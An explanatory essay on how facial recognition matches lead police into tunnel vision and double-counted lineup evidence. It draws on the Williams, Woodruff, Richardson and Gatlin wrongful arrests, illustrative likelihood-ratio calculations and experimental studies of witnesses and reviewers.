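# Tunnel vision and escalation of commitment after an algorithm names a suspect

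## Background: tunnel vision and suspects named by software

Tunnel vision, in a criminal investigation, means focusing on one suspect and selecting or filtering the evidence through the belief that this person is guilty. Lawyers and psychologists have studied it for more than twenty years, mostly in cases where the name came from a witness, an informer or a detective's hunch. Police now also get names from software, often from a facial recognition search, which compares a picture of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit in January 2020 was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to follow from a false face match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case summary by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him. His lawsuit made an unusual number of documents public, so readers can trace the error from one person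 to the next.

### From a surveillance still to an arrest

On October 2, 2018, a man spent two minutes in a Shinola store in Detroit and took five watches. The cameras filmed him from above and mostly from behind, and the brim of a baseball cap shaded his face. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives Williams's side of the lawsuit, Detroit police did nothing with the case for five months, then on March 8, 2019 sent three stills to the Michigan State Police and asked for a facial recognition search.

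An image examiner there, Jennifer Coulson, chose one still, cropped out the other people and ran it as the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The gallery, or database of known faces, held about 49 million mugshots, prison photos, and current and expired driving licence photos. Two recognition programs from different companies searched the gallery, and each returned 243 candidates, people whose pictures resembled the probe. An FBI system with its own database returned no candidates.

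Williams was ninth on one of the two lists, with a photo from an expired licence. The other program did not return him. His current licence photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, called its absence an obvious sign that the match was questionable, since both licence photos would have been of good quality. Williams's lawyers paid King, a biometrics researcher, for his opinion, but this point is hard to dispute.

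Coulson explained her choice under oath in *The videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). The software prints a similarity score under each picture, but she does not use it. She compares faces one at a time, feature by feature, typically about 25 if the probe is clear and up to 150 if it is poor. She could not recall how many she compared that day. She knew that Williams was missing from the second list but did nothing with the information. She did not check whether his licence was current. She said she was looking for "a viable candidate", someone the police should look into further. Her notes rated the probe image "poor" and recorded the hairline, eyebrows, jaw, ears and neck as hidden or not fully visible. A colleague received the probe and the photo of Williams, but none of the other 485 pictures, and approved the choice in four minutes.

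In May the case passed to a Detroit detective, Donald Bussa. A shop assistant had spoken with the thief face to face for about twenty-five seconds, but Shinola did not want to force its employees into court, and Bussa never showed an eyewitness a photo lineup. Instead, he showed six photos to a security contractor who had only watched the surveillance video. According to the ACLU's complaint, another detective had already told her that facial recognition had produced a match, and she had a still from the video with her while she looked at the photos. She picked Williams.

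Bussa wrote the request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported that facial recognition "came back with a hit" but did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. No supervisor in his chain of command was in the office, so a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience signed the request. Nobody had asked where Williams was during the theft. He was driving home from work, outside Detroit. Bussa thought the same man had probably committed other thefts, and the police had a licence plate from those, but nothing connected the plate to Williams.

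Officers handcuffed Williams in his driveway on January 9, 2020, in front of his wife and two small daughters. The next day two investigators working on other thefts showed him the still. He held it up next to his face, and they saw that it showed somebody else. They said they had no authority to release him. He went home about eight hours later, after some thirty hours in custody, with the charge still pending. Prosecutors dismissed it two weeks after the arrest. Williams sued in 2021, and the city eventually settled.

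Much of the account of what happened in Detroit comes from a document that lawyers wrote to win their case. The account of the search is more reliable because it rests largely on the testimony of the person who ran it. The two people who spotted the mistake had no part in the Shinola case and had the man in front of them. One case cannot show which of those two facts mattered more.

### How the search works

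The program first finds the face in the probe image and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It has already done the same for every picture in the gallery. It then compares the probe's template with each gallery template and computes a similarity score for each comparison.

The search program gives each gallery picture *g* a score *s(p, g)* against the probe *p*. If the operator's system has a threshold *t*, the program returns only the pictures that score at least *t*, which may be none. Without a threshold, it returns the *k* pictures with the highest scores, however low those scores are. King concluded that Michigan had set up its system without a threshold, or with one so low that it made no difference. Such a system can return a most similar face even when the offender is not in the gallery. All 243 candidates are wrong in that case, and at least 242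 are wrong if the offender is in the gallery and nobody appears twice. Nobody knew whether the watch thief had ever had his picture taken in Michigan.

A poor probe makes matters worse. King estimated that the thief's face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that false matches become much more likely below 35. When a face is smaller than the program's expected input, the software enlarges it by guessing the new pixels from their neighbours, so some of what it compares was never in the photograph. A larger gallery adds to the trouble, because it contains more lookalikes. (How probable it is that a given match is right is a separate calculation, and depends on more than the software.)

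Clare Garvie's *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an article for the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, divides a search into five steps: choosing the probe image, choosing the database, editing the probe, running the algorithm and reviewing the candidates. Garvie suspects that the last step is the riskiest, although agencies often present it as the safeguard. People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces, and experienced officers do no better than others. The reviewer's task is also unusually hard because the algorithm has selected candidates who look alike.

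An innocent candidate will tend to resemble the person on the video, because the software selects candidates by resemblance. Anyone who checks the lead by comparing the two pictures again is therefore likely to be impressed but will learn little. A name "from the computer" is also partly a human choice. Software narrowed 49 million pictures to 486, from which Coulson chose one. By the time the name reached the warrant request, her part had been left out and the name was presented as a facial recognition "hit". This mixed origin is common in algorithmic leads, which are names or pointers to people that software produces and police use to start or steer an investigation.

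### What "investigative lead only" asks of police

The report that Michigan sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that the result was "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest". Probable cause, the American legal standard for an arrest, means reasonable grounds, based on facts, to believe that this person committed the crime. The New York police have a similar rule, as does a policy template that the US Department of Justice published in 2017.

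Under the rule, police must treat the match like a tip. They may investigate the person, but they need other evidence before they arrest. The rule is useful only if that evidence is independent of the match. A detective could check where the suspect was, look for the stolen goods, or ask someone who saw the thief. The Detroit lineup looked like a further step but added almost nothing, because the contractor was comparing the same footage with the same man. As King observed, it makes little sense to reject a trained examiner's comparison as an identification and then accept one from a contractor with no better information.

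The rule also does not specify how much more evidence is enough. Garvie argues that police cannot know this, since no study had measured how reliable the algorithm and human reviewer are together, as investigators use them. The match has sometimes been nearly all the evidence. When police in New Jersey wrongly arrested Nijeer Parks, the detective's only additional step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot.

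The rule is also psychologically demanding because it requires a detective to investigate one named person, perhaps for months, while still regarding that person as only a possibility. Research on wrongful convictions gives reasons to doubt that people do this well.

### Tunnel vision and its possible causes

Martin (2004), in *Lessons about Justice from the "Laboratory" of Wrongful Convictions*, described tunnel vision as preconceptions and mental shortcuts that lead police to select evidence against their chosen suspect and to suppress or ignore evidence that points away from guilt. This definition combines a pattern with its cause. Separating them is clearer, so "tunnel vision" here means only the pattern visible in a case file, where there is one suspect, leads that nobody followed, and an alibi that nobody checked. Four other terms describe possible causes of this pattern.

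Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or remembering information in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Belief perseverance is narrower: keeping a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. Escalation of commitment concerns actions more than beliefs. People put more into a course of action after signs that it is failing, partly because of what they have already put in. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other information contradicts that output.

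A detective might dismiss a suspect's alibi for any of four reasons, and the case file would look much the same for each. He shows confirmation bias if he dismisses it because he already thinks the suspect is guilty, and would have accepted the same alibi from somebody else. He shows belief perseverance if he has just learned that the face match was worthless but still feels sure. He is escalating his commitment if he privately has doubts but has made the arrest and would have to explain it. He shows automation bias, the only one of the four that requires a machine, if he never examined the alibi because the software had given him a name.

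A careless detective might also have produced the same pattern. Detroit's police chief at the time called the Williams investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and carelessness is a serious rival explanation when the crime is a theft of five watches. Martin suspected that minor cases may be even more vulnerable to investigative shortcuts than notorious ones. Nothing in the Williams papers shows what Bussa believed, so the case establishes the pattern but not its cause.

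*The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (Findley and Scott, 2006) is the standard account of where tunnel vision comes from. Findley and Scott wrote it after DNA tests had cleared more than 170 convicted people in the United States over fifteen years. They found tunnel vision in almost every case, alongside the mistaken witnesses, false confessions and bad forensic work that other scholars had listed as separate causes. They traced it to three sources. The cognitive source is the ordinary difficulty of keeping an open mind, which includes the biases above. The institutional source is the pressure that roles in an adversarial system put on police and prosecutors to pursue a particular suspect too soon or too zealously. The normative source is the system's policies and rules, which sometimes require or teach tunnel vision. Many American courts, for example, will not let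 a defendant argue that someone else committed the crime unless the defence can tie that person to it directly.

The Williams case fits some parts of this scheme better than others. A timekeeping sergeant approved a warrant request, which was an institutional failure whatever anyone was thinking. On the normative side, the written rule discouraged tunnel vision, because the "lead only" warning on the lead report meant that police should keep looking.

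### Tunnel vision without software

The usual example comes from the Netherlands. In June 2000 an attacker killed a ten-year-old girl in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, and badly wounded the eleven-year-old boy who was with her. Police came to suspect a passer-by who had called them after he met the injured boy. He confessed under interrogation and then withdrew the confession. His work records made it nearly impossible for him to have been in the park at the time, the boy's description did not fit him, and the DNA was not his. The court convicted him anyway, and he lost his appeal. In 2004 another man confessed, whose DNA did match. (Researchers later built an experiment with German police officers on the case.)

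People came to suspect the passer-by, who was near the scene, without any program suggesting him. After that, even strong exculpatory evidence (evidence that points to innocence) failed to free him. Tunnel vision can therefore be severe without software, and anyone who blames software for it has to account for that.

*Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures* (Rossmo and Pollock, 2018) examines 50 failed investigations, chosen from 275 because they scored highest on how much information was available and how widely people agreed that the investigation had failed. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions and three were wrongful arrests; the rest were crimes that police should have solved or acted on. Forty-five of the 50 cases were murders. Two researchers, at least one of them an experienced major crime investigator, reviewed each case and mapped the factors that contributed to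 the failure and the causal links between them.

They found 363 contributing causes, about seven per case. Confirmation bias was the most common, in 37 of the 50 cases, followed by tunnel vision in 24. Both occurred in 20. Confirmation bias also came directly before the failure most often (22 cases, against five for tunnel vision) and had the most links to other factors. A typical chain began with a shocking crime and heavy press attention. Detectives rushed to judgment, moved too early from investigating the evidence to investigating a suspect, and then misjudged the evidence.

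Rossmo and Pollock complain that "tunnel vision" often serves as a vague umbrella term that includes confirmation bias, so the difference between the counts of 37 and 24 is partly a matter of labelling. The researchers also knew how each case had ended, and it is easier to see bias in a detective once one knows that the suspect was innocent. They had no successful investigations for comparison, and they concede that we have little idea how often the same circumstances lead to no error. The study shows that biased handling of evidence is common among well-documented failures, but it can't be used to estimate how much the bias raises the chance of failure.

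None of their forty causal factors is a lead from software, but one of them, the premature shift to a suspect, is closely related. In Detroit there was hardly a shift to make, because the police ran the face search first, and from the day the result came back the file contained a name and very little else. A telephone tip or a neighbour with a grudge can also give the police a name and little else. Detectives have always had to start from names that might be wrong, and they have often failed to let go of them. Would the same detective have dropped the same wrong name any sooner if it had come from a human informant, with the same evidence against it?

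## What a match and a lineup identification prove

A detective who keeps investigating a suspect after hearing an alibi may be right to do so, because the alibi may be false and the face match correct. Whether this persistence is an error depends on how much the match should raise a reasonable investigator's estimate of the probability of guilt, and how much the alibi should lower it. Probability theory gives a standard for both.

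### A match, then an alibi

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for police searches in general. Suppose the offender's picture is in the gallery with probability 0.5, the program ranks it first 80% of the time when it is there, and the search always returns someone. The top candidate is then the offender with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so that person is more likely to be innocent than guilty.

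The result depends heavily on the 0.5, the assumed probability that the offender is in the gallery. If that probability is 0.9, the top candidate is guilty with probability 0.72; if it is 0.2, the figure drops to 0.16. Police rarely know which value applies. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) points out that most academic research assumes that everyone in a probe image is also in the gallery. Real searches cannot assume that. An accuracy figure from such research therefore corresponds to the 80% in the example, not to the probability that the top candidate is guilty.

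Further evidence is easiest to add in the form of odds, meaning the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence. A probability of 0.40 is odds of 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable that evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if the suspect is innocent:

*odds after = odds before × P(evidence if guilty) / P(evidence if innocent)*

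Suppose the suspect produces a work record for the time of the crime, and innocent suspects can produce one like it twenty times as often as guilty ones. The record's likelihood ratio is 1/20, so the odds of guilt fall from 2/3 to 1/30, a probability of about 3%. A weaker alibi, such as a spouse's word, might have a likelihood ratio of 1/3, which would lower the probability to about 18%.

At 3%, police can still check whether the work record is genuine, but they have no good reason to treat the man as the probable offender while they do.

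### Adding a lineup

In many cases the next step is a photo lineup. A witness usually looks at six photographs, one of the suspect and the others of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made an obvious mistake, but picking the suspect counts as evidence of guilt.

Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent one 5% of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises the odds of guilt from 2/3 to 8, and the probability from 40% to 89%.

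The 5% figure applies when the police found the suspect for a reason unrelated to his face, such as a grudge or a fingerprint. An innocent man found by a face search probably looks like the offender, whose face the witness is trying to remember. If witnesses pick an innocent look-alike 30% of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 2, and a pick raises the probability that he is the offender from 40% to only 57%.

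Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each one accounts for the evidence already counted. After a face search, the denominator of the identification's likelihood ratio should be the chance that a witness picks an innocent person *whom the search ranked first*. Using the 5% instead counts the suspect's resemblance to the offender twice, once as a match and once as an identification.

| Evidence so far | Pick counted as if from an ordinary lineup (5%) | Pick counted as of a look-alike (30%) |
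|---|---|---|
| Match | 40% | 40% |
| Match and alibi | 3% | 3% |
| Match and one pick | 89% | 57% |
| Match, one pick and alibi | 29% | 6% |
| Match and two picks | 99% | 73% |
| Match, two picks and alibi | 83% | 12% |

With one pick and the same alibi, double counting the evidence puts the suspect's probability of guilt at 29%, which keeps him a serious suspect. Counting it correctly gives 6%, which makes his guilt very doubtful. With two picks, double counting outweighs the alibi. Even the 12% is probably too high, because both witnesses are looking at the same man. If the first witness picks him although he is innocent, he probably looks unusually like the culprit, so the second has a more than 30% chance of picking him too.

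A detective who is 99% sure of a suspect's guilt and still 83% sure after hearing an alibi has given the alibi its full weight, even if he looks stubborn. His mistake was to treat the earlier lineup identification as independent of the algorithm's match. This makes tunnel vision hard to diagnose from a case file, where he would look much like a detective who ignored the alibi because he had already made up his mind.

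A human informant's tip can lead to the same double counting if it is based on resemblance. If an informer names a man because of a rumour and a witness then picks him from a lineup, the pick deserves something like the higher likelihood ratio. But if police broadcast a surveillance still and a viewer calls to say it looks like a neighbour, the caller has also chosen by resemblance, so a lineup pick is worth less. The double counting comes from searching many faces for a likeness, whether people or software do the searching, though software can search far more faces.

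### Do larger galleries produce worse lineups?

The 30% in the example is a guess. The first experiment to test the idea appeared in July 2026. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, asked whether witnesses make more mistakes when the innocent suspect comes from a larger gallery. (One of the authors is Michael King, the expert whom Robert Williams's lawyers hired.)

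The researchers used police mugshots from a research collection, all of Black men, who were the largest group in it. Eight men, picked at random, played the culprits. For each culprit, the researchers ran a face search on one photo in galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images. They excluded all his other pictures, so the top result was always an innocent man. Each top result became the suspect in a lineup of six. The five fillers were the 21st to 25th most similar faces in the 5,000-image gallery, so they looked somewhat like the culprit without being the closest likenesses. Lineups for the same culprit differed only in the suspect. One further lineup contained the culprit himself.

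The witnesses were 104 students at the University of Notre Dame, who each saw six lineups. Before each lineup, a student studied a photo of the culprit, then sorted eight other photos into pictures of him and pictures of other people. The student had to sort them correctly before going on. After a minute's break, the student saw the six lineup photos one at a time and answered yes or no to each. Students also rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

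| Suspect in the lineup | Picked suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody | Mean confidence of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 55% | 15% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Innocent, from 500 images | 8% | 32% | 60% | 5.8 |
| Innocent, from 5,000 images | 9% | 34% | 57% | 5.4 |
| Innocent, from about 24,000 images | 20% | 42% | 38% | 6.2 |

When the innocent suspect came from one of the two smaller galleries, students picked him hardly more often than the average filler. When he came from the largest, they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler and more than twice as often as the suspects from the smaller galleries. The likely reason is that he looked more like the culprit the students remembered. The software's average similarity score between culprit and innocent suspect rose from 0.18 to 0.25 to 0.41 as the gallery grew, while the suspect's similarity to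 the five fillers hardly changed.

These percentages can replace the guesses in the worked example. A pick has a likelihood ratio of about 55/8, or 6.7, with the smallest gallery and about 55/20, or 2.7, with the largest. A pick would raise a 40% probability of guilt to 82% in the first case and 64% in the second. The comparison is rough because the lineups with the culprit and the lineups from the largest gallery used partly different culprits.

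The evidence that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes is weaker than the summary of Argueta and colleagues' paper suggests. Students who picked someone from the lineup for the 24,000-image gallery were more confident than those who did so for the 5,000-image gallery, but not significantly more confident than those who did so for the 500-image gallery. These averages also include students who picked fillers, so they don't isolate confidence in the innocent suspect. The group whose lineup included the culprit was the most confident, so confidence still carried some information.

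The main result also depends entirely on the largest gallery, because picks of the innocent suspect did not rise between 500 and 5,000 images. The researchers had to take that gallery from a later release of the mugshot collection, and they replaced two of the six culprits at the same time. Similarity rose more with this fivefold increase in gallery size than with the earlier tenfold increase, so size may not have been the only thing that changed. The 20% also represents only about 21 picks.

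It is hard to doubt that a larger gallery will tend to contain more innocent people who look like the offender. Suppose a random innocent person has one chance in a million of passing for the offender. A gallery of 24,000 pictures will usually contain no such person, while one of 49 million, like Michigan's, will contain about 49. For this reason, Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably larger in real searches. That seems likely, but no one has run the experiment with a gallery of that size, or with witnesses who saw a crime instead of studying a photograph.

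The American Psychological Association's 2020 guidelines on eyewitness evidence recommend that police have evidence that a person committed the particular crime before putting that person in a lineup, a standard called evidence-based suspicion. The usual argument for this rule is that when police fill lineups on hunches, more of the suspects are innocent, so more of the picks are mistakes. It is debatable whether a face match alone meets the standard, since 40% is well above a hunch. But a match also makes the pick that follows weaker evidence, which is a second reason to want other evidence first. Indiana made such evidence a legal requirement in 2026.

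### How often people catch a false match

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well 801 untrained volunteers did a simplified version of the review that police examiners carry out. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs of faces. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial face recognition program would have accepted as the same person, at settings of varying strictness. The other three pairs each showed one person.

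The volunteers caught more than 90% of the false matches from the loosest settings and about 80% from the strictest. A strict setting produces fewer false matches, but those that remain are the most convincing. At the strict end, volunteers accepted false matches from the worst of four programs almost twice as often as from the best, though all four were similarly accurate.

The volunteers' results are decent evidence that human review is worth having. They accepted 67% of the true pairs and 21% of the hardest false ones, so their approval has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. In the worked example, it would raise the top candidate's probability from 40% to 68%. Trained examiners would probably do better.

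Reviewers would probably do worse in practice, for several reasons. The photographs were all sharp and taken from the front. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as catching the error, but a detective with no other leads may not treat it that way. Volunteers saw one pair at a time instead of choosing from a list of similar faces. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Australian government face examiners made more false identifications and found the right person less often when the lists were longer. Nobody told the volunteers that a program had declared a match.

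Poor images make the task much harder. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 untrained people pairs of mugshots, one clear and the other shrunk and then enlarged to imitate low resolution. Participants were right 66% of the time with 30 pixels between the eyes, 58% with 15, 51% with 10 and 36% with 5. At roughly the resolution of the Shinola probe, people would be right about six times in ten. Participants' certainty fell much less than their accuracy, from 79% to 71%, on a scale where 100% means that every answer was a firm yes or no. The researchers had chosen pairs that are difficult for software and did not count "unsure" as correct, which helps to explain why accuracy fell below 50%.

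Software did far better with the same pictures. It got at least 95% of the pairs right at every resolution down to 10 pixels, but did worse than people at 5. In an earlier study, *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification* (Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues, 2024), 237 people watched real crime videos and then tried to pick out the culprits from lineups. An open-source program given the same videos was better at telling culprits from innocent people. So a face match may well be better evidence than the human judgment that supposedly confirms it. But this doesn't help an innocent candidate, because the person reviewing the match may be unable to see what is wrong with it.

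Blur and low resolution can also cause the software to miss the offender. In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) degraded computer-generated faces and searched for them in a small gallery of 167. Misses rose as the pictures got worse, while false matches were most common when the pictures were close to their original quality. The second result depends on a setting. The program returned only faces that passed a similarity threshold, so a badly blurred probe tended to produce no name. Without a threshold, it would have returned a name anyway, so the result is not reassuring for police who search bad footage without one.

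### Confirmation by people who already know

A second opinion adds the most when the person giving it doesn't know the first. An officer's "yes, that's him" is informative only if the officer would often have said no to an innocent candidate. If an officer who has heard about the match says yes to nearly everyone, the likelihood ratio approaches 1, and the odds that the candidate is the culprit barely change. This also applies to a witness who has heard about the match, as the security contractor in the Williams case reportedly had. Experiments on machine authority are needed to measure how strongly such knowledge affects people, but any bias toward saying yes makes the confirmation weaker evidence than the same words from someone who had heard nothing.

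Reviewers and witnesses also tend to make the same mistakes. The false matches that get past a reviewer are those in which the innocent person looks most like the offender, and witnesses are likely to pick those same people. Multiplying the reviewer's 3.2 by the witness's 2 would therefore overstate the case against the suspect.

Witnesses can also become worse at recognising a culprit if they see a look-alike before the lineup. In *Digital Detectives*, Elphick, Philpot and colleagues (2021) showed 285 people a film of a bag theft. Some then browsed a mock social media site that included a look-alike of the thief. A week later, only 11% of this group picked the real thief from a lineup that contained him, compared with about 45% of the others. When the lineup contained the look-alike instead, people who had seen him online did not make significantly more mistakes than the others, so seeing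 him beforehand did not appear to lead witnesses to accuse him.

Elphick and colleagues review earlier work on a "commitment effect", in which witnesses who have identified someone once tend to choose the same person again, whether or not they were right the first time. A second identification by the same witness therefore adds little evidence to the first.

### Porcha Woodruff and Jalil Richardson

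Argueta and colleagues list nine wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup after a face search. In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU counted a total of 15 people whom American police were publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. Known errors like these show that a match and a lineup pick can both implicate the same innocent person, but they can't show how often this happens, because nobody has a count of the cases in which the combination was right.

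In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and spent ten hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). Police had run video from a petrol station through facial recognition, which returned an old booking photo of her. The victim then picked her from a lineup in which police used her photo from an old driving licence, although a newer licence photo existed.

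Woodruff was in the lineup because software had found that she looked like the woman in the video, so using a different photograph of her did not make the lineup independent of the search.

The victim's description of the carjacker had not mentioned a pregnancy. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a victim would mention a pregnancy as advanced as the suspect's four times out of five. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1/5. Someone who had counted the lineup as ordinary evidence and reached 89% would drop to 62%, and would probably still go ahead with the arrest. Someone who had allowed for the look-alike and reached 57% would drop to 21%.

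Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Woodruff sued the officer who had prepared the arrest warrant. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024), the ACLU argued in her support that the unreliable search had tainted the investigation and that police lacked probable cause. Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but ruled for the officer in August 2025. She found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer was not immediately aware of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice. Woodruff's lawyer has said that an appeal is under way, according to the Michigan Chronicle's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*.

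A federal judge in Kentucky reached a different result in November 2026, refusing to dismiss a lawsuit by a man whom police had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. The detective is accused of relying on a face recognition match alone. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The effect of such a rule depends heavily on what courts accept as corroboration, and a witness's identification is the easiest kind for police to obtain.

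Jalil Richardson's case had more apparent corroboration than almost any other. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a parking lot and later learned it was stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card. A deputy ran the surveillance video and the card through the software, which returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85%. The sheriff's office described what followed in a statement printed in Action News Jax's *JSO*. The buyer and his brother, who had been at the sale, separately picked Richardson from a photo lineup. One judge signed a warrant. After a hearing at which the buyer identified Richardson again, a second judge also found probable cause.

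Richardson spent about a month in jail in North Carolina and almost two more in Florida, according to WSOC TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* (2026). He lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. Prosecutors dropped the case in May 2026, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the thief sold the car.

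The sheriff's office objects to calling this a facial recognition error and insists that the search was only one tool among many. The objection has some merit, because both brothers had spent about half an hour with the seller, much longer than most witnesses get, and they chose Richardson themselves. But apart from "other evidence" that the office mentions without describing, everything in its account depends on his face. The software found a likeness, the buyer and his brother saw the same likeness, and the buyer saw it again in court, where the commitment effect would have favoured the man he had already picked. The judges assessed what the police brought them and found no new facts about the crime. The 85% measured how similar two pictures were, not the probability that Richardson was the seller. The timesheets were the first evidence in the published account that didn't depend on his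 appearance.

In a later statement, which Action News Jax also printed, the sheriff's office described the lineup as including "other potential suspects". This may be loose wording. If it is accurate, some of the people in the lineup were not proper fillers, and a witness who guessed could have incriminated one of them without anyone recognising the mistake.

### When nobody mentions the search

Cuellar and colleagues note that police often use facial recognition without telling defendants or their lawyers. Because the match counts only as a lead, police may report only that a witness identified the suspect in a lineup. Courts have begun to require disclosure of facial recognition use.

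A judge who reads such a report has no reason to suspect a look-alike. The judge would sensibly assume that police had some ordinary ground for suspicion and that an innocent suspect would have had about a 5% chance of being picked. On the figures in the example, the judge would then put the probability of guilt at 89%, when the right answer is 57%. The judge would be reasoning correctly from a report that left out how police found the suspect, the one fact that changes how much the pick proves.

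Disclosing the search does not by itself prevent double counting. Prosecutors in Richardson's case knew about the search, yet they treated the 85% match and the two eyewitness identifications as three grounds when they were largely one. They told Action News Jax that the match and the identifications together had been enough for probable cause.

Without disclosure, though, the defence cannot make the correction. A defence lawyer who knows about the search can ask how large the gallery was, how many candidates came back, who chose among them, and what other photographs of the client exist. Bhatta and colleagues developed a method that uses those other photographs. When the top candidate has several pictures in the gallery and all but the matching one rank far down the list, this suggests that the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. The absence of Williams's current licence photo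 from both lists was a warning of this kind.

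## How a named suspect narrows the search for evidence

In the worked example, a work record cuts the probability of a suspect's guilt from 40% to 3%, but only if somebody asks for it. Before police have a suspect, they try to find out who committed the crime, and almost any fact about it may help. Once they have a name, it is natural to ask instead whether they can show that this person did it. Some inquiries, such as showing the suspect's picture to a witness, then come to mind more easily than others, such as finding out who else could have done it.

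### Christopher Gatlin and the metro card

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) gives a clear example. In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, so badly on a train platform near St. Louis that he remembered almost nothing about it. The detective on the case, Matthew Shute, at first searched widely, studying surveillance video, canvassing homeless shelters and calling Feldman repeatedly. Months later he ran a still from the video through a facial recognition search of local mugshots, although a hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The software returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Christopher Gatlin, who had no apparent connection with the scene.

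When police filed a complaint, their only further evidence was a photo lineup. Feldman first put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to another man, then said he wasn't sure which of the two it was. A detective encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and he picked Gatlin. A judge later threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Gatlin had spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off his ankle monitor while on conditional release.

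Gatlin says the officers who came to arrest him asked whether he had a metro card in his wallet, and handcuffed him after he said no. A card would have weakly linked him to the trains, so not having one should have counted slightly in his favour, but the officers arrested him anyway.

Police first approached Gatlin eight months after the attack. He believes he spent that day at home with his family, but he isn't certain and has no proof. Such a delay hurts an innocent suspect more than it hurts the case against him, because memories of an ordinary day fade within weeks, while a still and a mugshot look just as similar a year later. If police wait to ask for an alibi and the suspect can't provide one, they may take that as a sign of guilt when it is mostly a result of their delay.

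### What an unasked question is worth

Investigators can also use likelihood ratios to judge, before making an inquiry, whether it is worth making. The top candidate in the worked example had a 40% probability of guilt. Suppose that 60% of innocent suspects and 3% of guilty ones can produce a convincing work record. These percentages are also invented, and they give the same ratio of 20 to 1 as before.

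If the detective asks and the suspect has a record, the probability of guilt is

*(0.40 × 0.03) / (0.40 × 0.03 + 0.60 × 0.60) = 3%*

If he has none, it is

*(0.40 × 0.97) / (0.40 × 0.97 + 0.60 × 0.40) = 62%*

Suppose the detective instead compares the two photographs again. The software chose the candidate because the photographs look alike, so the detective might say "same man" for 90% of guilty candidates and 80% of innocent ones. That answer would raise the probability of guilt from 40% to 43%, while "different man" would lower it to 25%. He would say "same man" about five times in six, so this check would usually change the probability very little.

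Even a detective who only wants to build a case would do better to ask about the work record, since a suspect without one looks considerably guiltier. But people tend to look for what they would expect to find if their belief were true, and a detective who believes the suspect is guilty doesn't expect a work record to exist.

If nobody looks for an alibi, the probability of guilt should stay at 40%. But if a supervisor sees no alibi in the file and wrongly assumes that somebody looked for one, she will treat the suspect as 62% likely to be guilty.

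### Experiments on what people choose to investigate

For her doctoral research at the University of Michigan, Barbara O'Brien wrote a realistic mock murder file containing lineups, ballistics reports and interviews with 22 witnesses. Early on, the file points to Bill Briggs. The victim had fired him some months before, he had no alibi, and a shop assistant hesitantly identified him as a man who had bought cigarettes three blocks away, fifteen minutes before the shooting.

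In later pages, police find an unregistered gun of the right calibre in Briggs's apartment, which strengthens the case against him. Other details weaken it. The shooting probably happened an hour later than police had thought, so some other people no longer have alibis. The victim's nephew had a gambling problem and stood to inherit half of a considerable fortune. A man who didn't fit Briggs's description tried to pawn items like those missing from the house.

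In the suspect-naming experiments, O'Brien asked some readers halfway through reading who they thought had done it. Almost all named the obvious suspect and still tended to suspect him at the end, according to *The Butler Did It, of Course!*, a blog post about her work with Phoebe Ellsworth. O'Brien then measured what readers remembered, how they interpreted ambiguous evidence, which lines of inquiry they wanted police to follow, and whom they thought guilty. Readers who had named a suspect early were more biased towards confirming his guilt than those who had not, unless O'Brien had them argue against their choice.

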